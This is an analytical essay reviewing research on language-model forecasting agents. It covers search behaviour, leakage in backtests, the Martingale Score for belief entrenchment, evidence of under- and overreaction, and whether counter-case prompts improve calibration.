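The number of searches an agent runs is not a good measure of how open-minded it is, and a training experiment shows why. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model did its own research on each question and gave a probability. Its reward was 1 minus its Brier score, so it got no reward for searching itself.

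On 265 new questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 before training to 0.128 after, a 31% improvement. Two other versions of the experiment produced improvements of 34% and 39%. Attempted searches also fell, from 3.8 to 2.25 per run.

Afifi and colleagues say the trained model was less likely to search again after getting no usable results. The software allowed only three web searches per run, but the untrained model averaged 3.8 attempts, so it sometimes kept trying after using them up. The trained model lost no search results by dropping those extra attempts.

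Despite its better calibration, it was not a good forecaster. Its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but both did slightly worse than they would have by always saying 50%. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had left out those where the market was already nearly certain, but the market price still scored 0.189.

One run by the trained model shows how little we can learn from the count. The question, dated June 11, 2026, was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. The model's estimate started at 15% and fell to 8% over the first five steps. For most of that time, the model listed the evidence against its view as "None identified yet". But two of its three searches were about Trump's position in 2024, so they were unlikely to find any. The last search happened to return an April 2026 article about ongoing nuclear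 negotiations, and the model raised its estimate to 75%. It then noticed that the talks were going through mediators, while the question required Trump to attend in person. It submitted 20%, and no such meeting took place.

Models that search more don't clearly forecast better either. In the test by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran eight times as many searches as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored half a point higher. GPT-6 Astra beat both with about six searches per question. Reading may matter more than searching, because the models that read more pages generally gained more from having search (a rank correlation of 0.83). But that correlation comes from eight models, which differ in many other ways.

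Lee and colleagues compared forecasts by a single model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its skill relative to the market was −0.811 with one to three searches, 0.109 with four to seven, 0.007 with eight to twelve and −0.115 with more. These scores don't show that the agent should stop at seven searches, because it probably searched more on difficult questions, and the difficulty may explain the lower scores. The very low score for one to three searches may come from questions where the market's forecast was close to 0% or 100%. The market's error on those questions is so small that even a slightly worse forecast gets a very negative skill score.

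To judge whether an agent tested its forecast, a researcher has to read the queries, check whether any of them could have turned up evidence against the forecast, and see whether the forecast changed when one did. Counting the searches isn't enough. The Brazil agent ran 17, but none looked for reasons the government might want the bill passed now. An agent may keep searching because it hasn't yet found support for its forecast, while one that stops after a single decisive result may still be open-minded.

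### When later information leaks into a test

These tests are mostly backtests, run after the outcome is known, so a search can accidentally return the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well Google's date filter prevents this. For each of 393 resolved questions, they searched Google for pages dated before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one gave away the answer.

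Some websites had updated an old page without changing its date, or displayed the wrong date. Others put new headlines beside old articles. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles came with a link to news of a December 2023 launch. A page can also reveal the answer by leaving something out. One timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

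El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to the model gpt-oss-120b for 93 questions where they had found a page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks, 0.242 with pages containing no later information, and 0.244 with no pages. Because they chose questions with leaks, the average effect on a backtest would be smaller.

Pages that leak the outcome make search look more useful than it is. They can also make an agent look more open-minded, since they will overturn almost any first guess. Filters can make an agent look less thorough than it is. This may have happened in the run about Trump and Iran, where the software blocked two of the pages the model tried to open.

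TimeSeek relied on date-filtered web search, so leaks may account for some of its gains. The news archive used by Wang and colleagues is safer because it contains only pages saved before July 1, 2026. On its own, the archive produced about four fifths of the total gain from search, so most of that gain is probably real. But an archive doesn't help if the outcome is already in the model's training data. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 from BTF-2 because its training data ran to January 2026 and the questions had resolved the month before.

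## Whether models revise enough when the evidence changes

A model that finds good evidence can still revise its forecast by the wrong amount. Suppose it starts at 70% and reads a report that should bring it down to 50%. It has underreacted if it stops at 60% and overreacted if it drops to 30%. Belief entrenchment is a pattern across many questions in which high initial forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall.

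Researchers test for entrenchment by checking whether the starting forecast predicts the direction of the revision. They need some idea of how far the model should have moved its forecast to test for underreaction or overreaction. They can compare its revisions with what later happened, with a known correct answer, or with the revisions of human forecasters.

A model can underreact to all new evidence and still pass a test for entrenchment that checks whether the starting forecast predicts the later change. For example, a forecaster might start with well-calibrated forecasts but always move them half as far as it should. The correct changes average zero at every starting forecast, so changes half that size also average zero, and the starting forecast doesn't predict the change.

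### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures entrenchment with a single number. The score is based on the rule that an honest forecaster should expect its next revision to average zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. According to *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026), the economist William Nordhaus used a similar rule, "weak efficiency", for series of forecasts about the same event.

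For each question, let b be the starting belief and Δb the change in belief. The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the change from the starting belief:

Δb = M × b + constant + error

M = Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b)

The covariance in the numerator is the average of Δb × b minus the average of Δb times the average of b. If the forecaster follows the rule, the changes average zero among forecasts that start at the same probability, such as 30%. The average of Δb across all forecasts is then zero. The average of Δb × b is also zero, because among forecasts with the same b, multiplying every change by b leaves their average at zero. The covariance and M are therefore zero, apart from chance.

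Suppose three forecasts start at 20%, 50% and 80% and end at 17%, 50% and 83%. The change rises from −3 to +3 points as the start rises by 60 points, so M is 6/60, or 0.1. M is positive when forecasts spread apart in the direction they already leaned and negative when they move closer together.

He and colleagues calculated the score for six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now several generations old. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket. They also judged opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views, and predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. In the main set-up, a model reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o, as judge, then read the steps and assigned a probability after each one.

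The score was positive in 51 of these 54 step-by-step settings, each combining a model, a subject and one of three prompts. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. All 18 forecasting scores were positive, and 15 were statistically significant.

A third of the settings used a prompt to argue only for the model's existing belief, which should entrench that belief. With no special prompt, the forecasting scores still averaged about 0.031. Oddly, all three negative scores came from the one-sided prompt on the paper review task.

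Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest forecasting score without a special prompt, a slope of 0.0764. At that slope, a forecast that starts at 80% drifts about 2.3 points more per reasoning step than one that starts at 50% (30 × 0.0764). At the forecasting average of 0.037, the difference is about 1.1 points. These differences are small, but if the higher slope held for five steps, the gap between the two forecasts would grow from 30 points to about 43.

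### What a positive score can mean

A positive score doesn't always mean that the model is favoring its first guess. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to each event in a group where 80% happen, and a 40% chance to each event in a group where 20% happen. After more reasoning, it revises these forecasts to 80% and 20%.

| | Events that happen 80% of the time | Events that happen 20% of the time | Brier score |
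|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Final forecast | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Change | +20 points | −20 points | |

The starting forecasts differ by 20 points and the changes differ by 40, so the Martingale Score is +2, about 26 times the highest unprompted forecasting score. But the final forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score has improved.

This model breaks the rule because its revisions were predictable, but the mistake was in its starting forecasts, which were too close to 50%. The score shows that the first and last forecasts can't both be sound, but not which one is wrong. The system built by Alur and colleagues corrects for hedging by pushing final forecasts away from 50%, and that correction would also produce a positive Martingale Score.

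A model that underreacts at first and catches up later also gets a positive score. If early evidence justified 80% but the model went only to 60%, its later rise to 80% looks the same as entrenchment.

He and colleagues found some evidence that the drift they measured was harmful. Forecasts tended to be less accurate in settings where the Martingale Score was further from zero. Step-by-step forecasts were slightly better than always saying 50% when the score was zero, and slightly worse when it was 0.04. The association also appeared in regressions that controlled for differences such as the model and the prompt. If most positive scores came from models correcting an overly cautious start, higher scores should go with more accurate forecasts.

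But these are comparisons between settings, so a third factor could explain the association. For example, a model that reasons poorly might both drift more and forecast worse. He et al. didn't find the association for paper review, where the outcomes are noisy, and they found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. For forecasting questions, researchers could compare calibration before and after the reasoning to test whether the model is correcting a hedged first forecast or becoming too confident in its first guess. Calibration would improve in the first case and worsen in the second.

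The way He and colleagues measured beliefs adds another doubt. They asked the judge for its own probability as an independent observer, not for an estimate of what the tested model believed. Even the starting belief, recorded before the first reasoning step, was the judge's. The judge also received all the steps at once. It was told to base each probability only on the steps up to that point, but if the conclusion influenced its earlier answers, they would already lean toward that conclusion and later answers would move further in the same direction, which would raise the score.

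Two human raters each gave probabilities on about 20 questions, and their answers correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. This shows that different readers found the same arguments convincing, but not that the models themselves grew more confident.

The models in this study also received no new information while they reasoned. The result is therefore relevant to what happens while an agent thinks between searches, but is only weak evidence about how it responds to a search result.

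### Revisions after real news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used a benchmark called EvolveCast to test how language models respond to news. It has 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a news item. To find news that mattered, they searched for articles from the week before a forecaster commented on the question and kept the one most similar to the comment.

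Yuan and colleagues had each model forecast the question twice, once as of the date of the question and once as of the date of the news, with the news item in the prompt. They then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. They used the crowd rather than the final outcome to judge how far a headline should move a forecast, because a headline can be good evidence for something that then doesn't happen.

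The six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Three were trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and the others were ordinary models of the same sizes. When they stated their confidence in words, their forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of cases. Picking one of the three directions at random would match the crowd in 33% of cases.

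The models did better when the prompt asked only which way the news should move the forecast. The two larger reasoning models then matched the crowd's direction 47% and 49% of the time, and they strongly favoured "no change". When they gave probabilities, the same two models matched the crowd's direction less often if the prompt included all the earlier news items.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models underreact. That may be right for these models, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The gap between a model's change and the crowd's was typically about 15 points. Their main measure of revision size squares that gap, so it doesn't show whether the model moved too little or too much.

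The comparison with the crowd also isn't quite fair. Between the two dates, the crowd could read everything published about the question, while the model was given one short item. A forecaster with less new evidence should often revise its forecast less. Giving the model all the collected items reduces this difference but doesn't remove it, since they are only titles and headlines. The crowd may also revise too much or too little, even if its forecasts are well calibrated overall.

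The scales also make revisions harder to measure. Models answered with a whole number from 1 to 10, so a model whose estimate moved from 60% to 63% would probably have given the same answer twice. Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 9%. A rise from 50% to 90% therefore counts as 20 points, while a fall from 50% to 10% counts as 41.

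Even without these problems, models this small would be a poor guide to current forecasting agents, which use far larger ones. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 resolved questions from the prediction site Manifold. Each model forecast every question with four amounts of information, from none to a full briefing with analysis. Another language model wrote the briefings.

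When the writer didn't know the outcome, the average probability on the correct answer rose from 52% with no information to 57% with the full briefing. When the writer knew the outcome but was told not to reveal it, the probability rose from 52% to 69%. A check for explicit giveaways found them in fewer than 2% of cases. Either the informed writer chose and strengthened evidence for the right side, or the uninformed writer couldn't find much evidence that mattered. In both cases, how readily the models appear to revise depends on which set of briefings they read.

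The starting forecast also limits how much a model can improve. A model that initially assigns the right answer a 90% probability can gain at most 10 percentage points, compared with 50 for a model that starts at 50%. So a small revision can mean that the first forecast was already good, that the evidence was weak, or that the model failed to use it.

### Overreaction to laboratory results

Other studies from 2026 found the opposite fault. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments, added one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. They did not see the experiment that had directly tested the hypothesis, and its result was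 used as the correct answer.

Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each revision with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true. They measured both in log-odds, where doubling the odds always counts as the same amount of evidence. The slope between them, β, is 1 if the revisions are the right size on average, below 1 if the model overreacts, and above 1 if it underreacts.

Suppose a model moves from 50% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 4. If its β is 0.5, the evidence justified multiplying them by only 4^0.5, or 2, which gives 67%. If its β is 0.13, the evidence justified moving to about 55%.

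Every model had a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher values, but the only β statistically compatible with 1 was 0.89, for a version of the Qwen model that the researchers had trained on these tasks.

An agent can make accurate final forecasts even if it revises by the wrong amount after individual findings. Another trained version had the best Brier score in the study (0.177) but a β of only 0.41. It was also the most sensitive to the order of the evidence among the trained versions, giving extra weight to early findings.

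In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments over ten rounds. One task was to find the best combination of ingredients, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction, and the models saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A separate model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

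The Martingale Score was negative throughout. Beliefs also moved more than the loss of uncertainty justified, which is the sign of overreaction in Augenblick and Rabin's test. They moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. The pattern held whether the prompt gave full chemical names, gave only chemical properties, or disguised the task with unrelated labels such as makes of car. A second measure, based on which experiments the models chose, gave similar results.

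Akke and colleagues also found that random errors in the judge's readings of a model's beliefs push the Martingale Score below zero, even for a perfect forecaster. If a model's belief stays at 60% but the judge reads it as 65% and then as 60%, the belief appears to fall after the high reading, just as it would appear to rise after a low one. In a simulation with an ideal forecaster and noisy readings, the ordinary score was −0.035. A corrected version, which uses the belief from one step earlier to cancel the shared error, gave 0.002. Their finding of overreaction uses the corrected score.

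He et al. didn't make this correction. Since random errors lower the score, their positive results may understate the drift. But the correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, which may not be true when one judge gives all the probabilities in a single reply.

Random variation can also look like overreaction in the study by Igoe and colleagues. If a model's answer jumps by 10 points for no reason, the revision is larger but the hypothesis is no more likely to be true, so β falls. An unjustified jump is a mistake for anyone using the forecast, whatever its cause, but a model that gives erratic answers needs a different fix from one that consistently revises too much in response to weak results.

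### Forecasting the next number in a series

Series of random numbers allow a cleaner test, because the best forecast is known exactly. In these experiments, each new number equals the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, called the persistence, plus a random shock. The last number contains no information about the next when the persistence is 0, and is the best forecast of it when the persistence is 1.

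Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave Qwen3-32B 40 past numbers and asked for forecasts of the next two, then revealed one more number and asked again. This produced two forecasts of the same number, made one round apart. They then checked whether the revision between the two predicted the error that remained:

actual number − new forecast = b × (new forecast − old forecast) + constant + error

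If b is negative, upward revisions tend to overshoot. With a persistence of 0, b was −0.456, so a revision of 10 overshot by about 4.6 on average. With a persistence of 1, b was −0.260.

Random errors can distort this test in the same way. If the new forecast is 5 too high for any reason, the revision is 5 larger and the remaining error is 5 lower, which pushes b below zero. But the model also overweighted recent numbers in a test without that problem. When it forecast monthly share returns, each extra percentage point in the latest month's return raised its forecast for the following month by 0.39 points. After training on real returns, each extra point instead lowered the forecast by 0.12 points, because shares that have just done well tend to fall back slightly.

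Training also worked for the random series. After Gao and colleagues trained the model on the best possible forecasts for other series, b moved to between −0.073 and −0.027, no longer distinguishable from zero. When prompts instead told the model to be rational or to avoid extrapolating, it still clearly overreacted.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran almost the same experiment but showed the models graphs. They calculated the persistence implied by each model's forecasts and compared it with the true value. The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came close to the true value when forecasting one step ahead. The smaller models treated the series as more persistent than it was.

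For example, if the true persistence is 0.2 and the last number is 50, the best forecast for the next number is 10. A model that treats the persistence as 0.6 would predict 30.

The large models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead, where the last number has almost no influence unless persistence is high. They also did worse when the prompt explained what kind of formula generated the series. So their good one-step forecasts may not come from a sound general method. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer, stronger ones still overreacted to the laboratory results.

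### Why the results differ

The studies gave the models different kinds of information and judged them against different standards.

| Study | New information | Standard of comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | None, only further reasoning | Starting belief | Entrenchment |
| Yuan and colleagues | News items | Human crowd's revisions | Underreaction |
| Igoe and colleagues | Related experimental results | Whether the hypothesis was true | Overreaction |
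| Akke and colleagues | Results of chosen experiments | Earlier beliefs | Overreaction |
| Gao and colleagues | The next number in a series | The number that followed | Overreaction |
| Bini and colleagues | The next point on a graph | True persistence | Close to correct for large models, one step ahead |

One difference between the studies is whether the model receives any new evidence. Akke and colleagues point out that earlier studies found entrenchment where models had plenty of background knowledge but no data, and overreaction where they had weak data and no useful background knowledge. In their own tasks, models had both background knowledge and data, and they overreacted. The same agent could therefore become entrenched in its first guess while thinking, then overreact when a search returns new evidence.

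Whether a model revises enough probably also depends on the strength of the evidence. Akke and colleagues cite research in which people revise too much on weak signals and too little on strong ones, and in which language models also overreact to weak signals. A model would make both errors if its revisions varied too little with the strength of the evidence. Suppose one report should move a forecast from 50% to 52%, another should move it from 50% to 90%, and the model goes to 65% after either. It has overreacted to the weak report by 13 percentage points and underreacted to the strong one by 25.

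This would explain the laboratory results, because most of that evidence was weak. In the drug experiments, 88% of the results were inconclusive, and more than a third came from unrelated experiments included as controls. Most of them called for little change in the model's estimate. EvolveCast is more likely to find that models revise too little, because it compares a model's response to one news item with the response of a crowd that may have read dozens.

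Two of the forecasting failures described earlier are consistent with the same explanation. The model that trusted tariff headlines gave weak evidence too much weight, and the agent forecasting EU sanctions on Iran gave a good objection too little. But two failed forecasts by different models can't show how common either mistake is.

Model size explains less. The smaller models did worse in the graph experiment, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models in any of these studies, both overreacted.

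None of these experiments tested a current agent on real events with evidence of known strength. Researchers could do this by choosing several types of report, such as announcements of a scheduled vote, and counting how often the event followed each type in the past. They would ask the agent for a probability several times before it reads a report and several times after, to distinguish a revision from random variation. Then they could compare the size of the revision with the report type's track record, separately for weak and strong reports.

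Until someone does, a blanket correction is risky. Halving every revision in log-odds would help a model that overreacts to rumours. But if that model started at 50% and correctly moved to 80% after a report, the correction would leave it at 67%.

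## Does telling a model to look for the opposite case help?

A developer can change a model's instructions instead of correcting its revisions afterwards. A counter-case instruction tells the model to look for or argue the case against its leading answer. The idea comes from experiments on people.

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, and they were usually overconfident. Their probabilities became more realistic when they first listed reasons for and against each answer. In a second experiment, people chose an answer before writing down any reasons. Writing a reason against their choice made their confidence more realistic. Writing a reason for it did not, presumably because they had already thought of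 the supporting reasons.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty evaluate research on whether it deters murder. People tend to rate such a study more highly when it supports their side. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did less to correct this bias than telling them to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

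Both remedies worked on people who started out too confident or too one-sided, so some extra doubt was likely to help them. A language model may not start out that way. The remedies also didn't involve looking for new information, which a search agent can do.

### Two instructions for search agents

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on agents after a user had given them a wrong belief about a fictional fact. The first told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The second told it to open and read at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the effects in percentage points. "Opened" is the share of trials in which the agent opened evidence against the planted belief.

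| Model | Effect of the wrong belief on accuracy | Search against: accuracy | Search against: opened | Read both sides: accuracy | Read both sides: opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |
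| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Telling Sol to search for opposing evidence restored nearly all the accuracy it had lost. This makes sense, because Sol had rarely found that evidence but had answered correctly when it did.

Telling agents to read both sides helped less, probably because the instruction applied only to candidates they had already seen. An agent that has searched only for the name the user suggested may not know there is another candidate. Qwen3-Next's searches returned opposing evidence 8 percentage points less often with this instruction than without it.

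With the instruction, GLM-5 gained 30 points but opened opposing evidence hardly any more often, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used the evidence. The gain was larger than the 21 points GLM-5 had lost, so part of it may have been unrelated to the planted belief. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in about a fifth of trials even when the user suggested nothing, and the instruction may have led it to choose one more often.

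MiniMax opened more opposing evidence and became 10.5 points less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't explain why. One possible reason is that the instruction refers to the agent's current leading answer, not to the user's suggestion. If MiniMax had already switched to the right candidate, following the instruction would have meant looking for evidence against that candidate. The extra searches also counted toward a fixed limit of eight calls.

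Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory and ran them only with wrong suggestions. That favours the instructions, since arguing against a belief is most useful when the belief is false. The first instruction raised Luna's accuracy by 30 points when the user was wrong. If it lowered accuracy by 10 points when the user was right, it would help overall only when more than a quarter of users' suggestions were wrong. The 10 points are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the actual loss.

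These were also lookup tasks with one right answer. The agents stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, but the results for the instructions cover only whether the answers were right. A forecasting agent that finds a good objection to a 90% forecast has to decide how far to lower it, such as to 80% or 60%, and these tests didn't measure how well agents do that.

### Reminders to doubt, and debates

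He and colleagues tested a more general instruction on models forecasting real events. In their critical-thinking prompt, they told a model to consider that it might be wrong and to "be very cautious about reinforcing your existing beliefs". Separately, they had two copies of the same model debate the question from opposite sides. The table gives the Martingale Score for each. A positive score means that forecasts moved further in the direction they already leaned.

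| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | With critical-thinking prompt | Debate, no special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | −0.044 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.056 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | −0.093 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | −0.020 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

The critical-thinking prompt lowered the score for three models and raised it for three. The average fell from 0.031 to 0.018, but Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for over 90% of that drop. The average for the other five models hardly changed, from 0.022 to 0.021. When He and colleagues combined all their subjects and models, the difference between this prompt and no prompt was small and not statistically significant.

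They suggest that training may already have given models most of the benefit of such a prompt. It was easier to make the forecasting score worse. A prompt telling models to argue only for their existing belief doubled the average score, where higher is worse, to 0.062.

Debate looks more promising. He and colleagues ran it with each of the six models and three prompts. None of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative. But the debate scores are less precise than the others, so a real drift could have gone undetected. For example, DeepSeek R1's score was 0.056 in debate and 0.021 with ordinary reasoning, yet only the smaller score was statistically significant.

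Beliefs also moved less in debates than in ordinary reasoning. A forecaster whose beliefs never change has a Martingale Score of zero, so a low score can come from small updates as well as from unbiased ones. Debate didn't remove the drift on the other two subjects, Reddit opinions and paper review, where 15 of the 36 debate scores were significantly positive.

### Prompts scored on real forecasts

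A lower Martingale Score doesn't guarantee a better forecast. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy directly, comparing 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. It tested four models from 2024 on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. The models had no search tool, so a prompt could change only how they used the information they already had.

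The table shows the prompts closest to an instruction to look for the opposite case, and a few others for comparison. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement. The last column shows how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

| What the prompt asks for | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only a probability | – | 13.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 |
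| A list of pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| A pre-mortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| A review of its own reasoning for mistakes | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Caution about overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| A forecast uninfluenced by initial values | +0.001 | 11.9 |
| A dialogue between a believer in Yes and a believer in No | +0.009 | 13.9 |
| An explicit Bayesian calculation | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Five candidate answers, then a choice of the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

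In a pre-mortem, a forecaster imagines the outcome is already known and explains how it came about. In this version, the model was asked to do this twice, once for a Yes and once for a No.

Only the last two prompts had statistically significant effects in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. The gains from the pros-and-cons and pre-mortem prompts were small. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, and an improvement of 0.009 in that range raises the Brier Index by about one point. The margin of error for the pros-and-cons prompt ranges from an improvement of about 0.020 to a worsening of about 0.002, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

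The gain, if it is real, may come from writing out almost any sensible analysis before giving a number, rather than from considering the opposite. The plain prompt had no instruction to reason, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning improved the score slightly more than listing pros and cons did.

The prompts also affected models differently from people. Koriat and colleagues found that giving reasons against an answer reduced people's overconfidence. Here, listing pros and cons moved forecasts about 2 points further from 50% on average, as did the pre-mortem. The warning about overconfidence barely changed the average distance from 50%. But listing pros and cons produced more cautious forecasts than step-by-step reasoning did, so its effect depends on which prompt it is compared with.

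In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined several prompts and added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A long prompt that included base rates, pros and cons, and a pre-mortem improved the Brier score by 0.009. A prompt that combined the pre-mortem with imagining different scenarios worsened it by 0.004, although each part had seemed to help slightly on its own. Neither change was statistically significant, and we would expect reversals like this if the true effects are close to zero.

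None of these prompts exactly matches the instruction that worked for people. The pros-and-cons and pre-mortem prompts give equal space to both sides, so they don't single out the model's leading answer. The prompt that asked a model to review its own reasoning comes closer, but it asked for mistakes in general, so a model could correct a date or a sum without considering the opposite outcome.

The failure of the Bayesian prompt is a reason to be cautious about more elaborate prompts. It had the model start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information, and the resulting forecasts were the most extreme of all. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. Another possible reason is that the models treated overlapping facts as independent. Asking for facts on both sides wouldn't necessarily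 fix that, because a model could double-count objections too.

### Why more doubt can improve or worsen a forecast

Suppose telling a model to look for the opposite case works as it does in people and lowers the model's 90% forecasts to 80%. Whether this helps depends on how often those events happen. If they happen 75% of the time, the expected Brier score of a 90% forecast is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9², or 0.21. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

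| How often the events happen | Expected Brier score at 90% | Expected Brier score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In the first case, the model was overconfident, and the extra doubt improved both its calibration and its score. In the second, the model was already slightly too cautious, and the extra doubt made it more cautious. The two forecasts score equally well if the events happen 85% of the time.

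Some models need to be more confident, such as those whose hedging Alur and colleagues correct for, and a prompt that made them even less confident would work against that correction. The same instruction could also help a model on one kind of question and hurt it on another, so a developer should check a model's calibration before prompting it to look for the opposite case.

But searching for the opposite case can do more than make every forecast more cautious. Suppose the events that happen 75% of the time are of two kinds. Half happen 95% of the time, while the other half face a serious obstacle and happen 55% of the time. The model gives all of them 90% because it hasn't looked for obstacles.

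Lowering every forecast to 80% improves the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. Lowering them all to 75%, which is perfectly calibrated, improves it only slightly more, to 0.188. But if the model searches for obstacles and identifies which events have one, it can forecast 95% for the safe events and 55% for the others, which improves the expected score to about 0.148. Most of this improvement comes from better discrimination between the two kinds of event, rather than better calibration.

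An instruction to look for the opposite case may improve an agent's calibration just by making its forecasts less confident, so better calibration alone doesn't show that the agent found useful evidence. A simple statistical adjustment could lower every forecast to 75% without any search.

Asking a model for objections also changes how much each objection should count, because a model can write three plausible objections to almost any forecast. If it would have written them whether or not the event was going to happen, they are no reason to change the probability. The model should lower its forecast only if the objections are stronger than it would expect when the forecast is right, and raise it if a careful search finds only weak ones.

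Telling a model to look for the opposite case shouldn't predictably lower its confident forecasts, because a rational forecaster can't expect evidence to move its estimate in a particular direction. If it does lower them, either the first forecasts were too confident or the model is giving the objections too much weight. Comparing the forecasts from before and after the instruction with the outcomes would show which explanation is right.

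### Writing down the case against a forecast

An agent can also track opposing evidence throughout its research. Murphy's agent does this in a record it updates at every step. Murphy compared this agent with a simpler version that kept no such record. Both versions saw the market price if there was one, and each forecast was the average of five runs.

With the record, the overall Brier Index rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. It fell by 0.4 points for GPT-5.4, which could be due to chance. Murphy doesn't know why the record helped the two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4.

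The gains may have little to do with opposing evidence. They came almost entirely from market questions, where the index rose by 5.3 points for Pro and 4.1 for Flash. On the other questions, the changes were +0.7 and −0.1. Without the record, both models had done worse on market questions than the price they had been given. The record carries a probability from one step to the next, so it may have improved their forecasts by keeping them closer to that price.

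The variation between runs is consistent with this explanation. On market questions, the typical spread among a model's five forecasts fell from about 9 percentage points to 3 for Pro and from about 10 to 3 for Flash. The spread rose slightly for GPT-5.4, which didn't improve. Murphy also suggests that the record may have helped the agents write better search queries.

The two versions differed in other ways too. Only the prompt for the version with the record included instructions to estimate a base rate first, cite a source for each piece of evidence, explain every revision, and consider how recent and authoritative the sources were.

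If a run ended without a submitted forecast, the version with the record could use its latest estimate, while the other version defaulted to 50%. Murphy left out earlier results for the model Kimi K2.5 for this reason. Without the record, Kimi submitted a forecast on only 6.2% of market questions, so a large part of its apparent improvement came from finishing the task. To isolate the effect of listing opposing evidence, Murphy would have to compare the full record with one that lacks only that list.

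Murphy also tested a more formal way of considering the opposite. For each new set of search results, a model assumed that the answer to the question was Yes and rated how typical the results would be, from 0 to 10. In a separate call, it did the same assuming the answer was No. The ratio of the two ratings determined how far the forecast moved. The method resembles the question that Lord, Lepper and Preston had people ask themselves.

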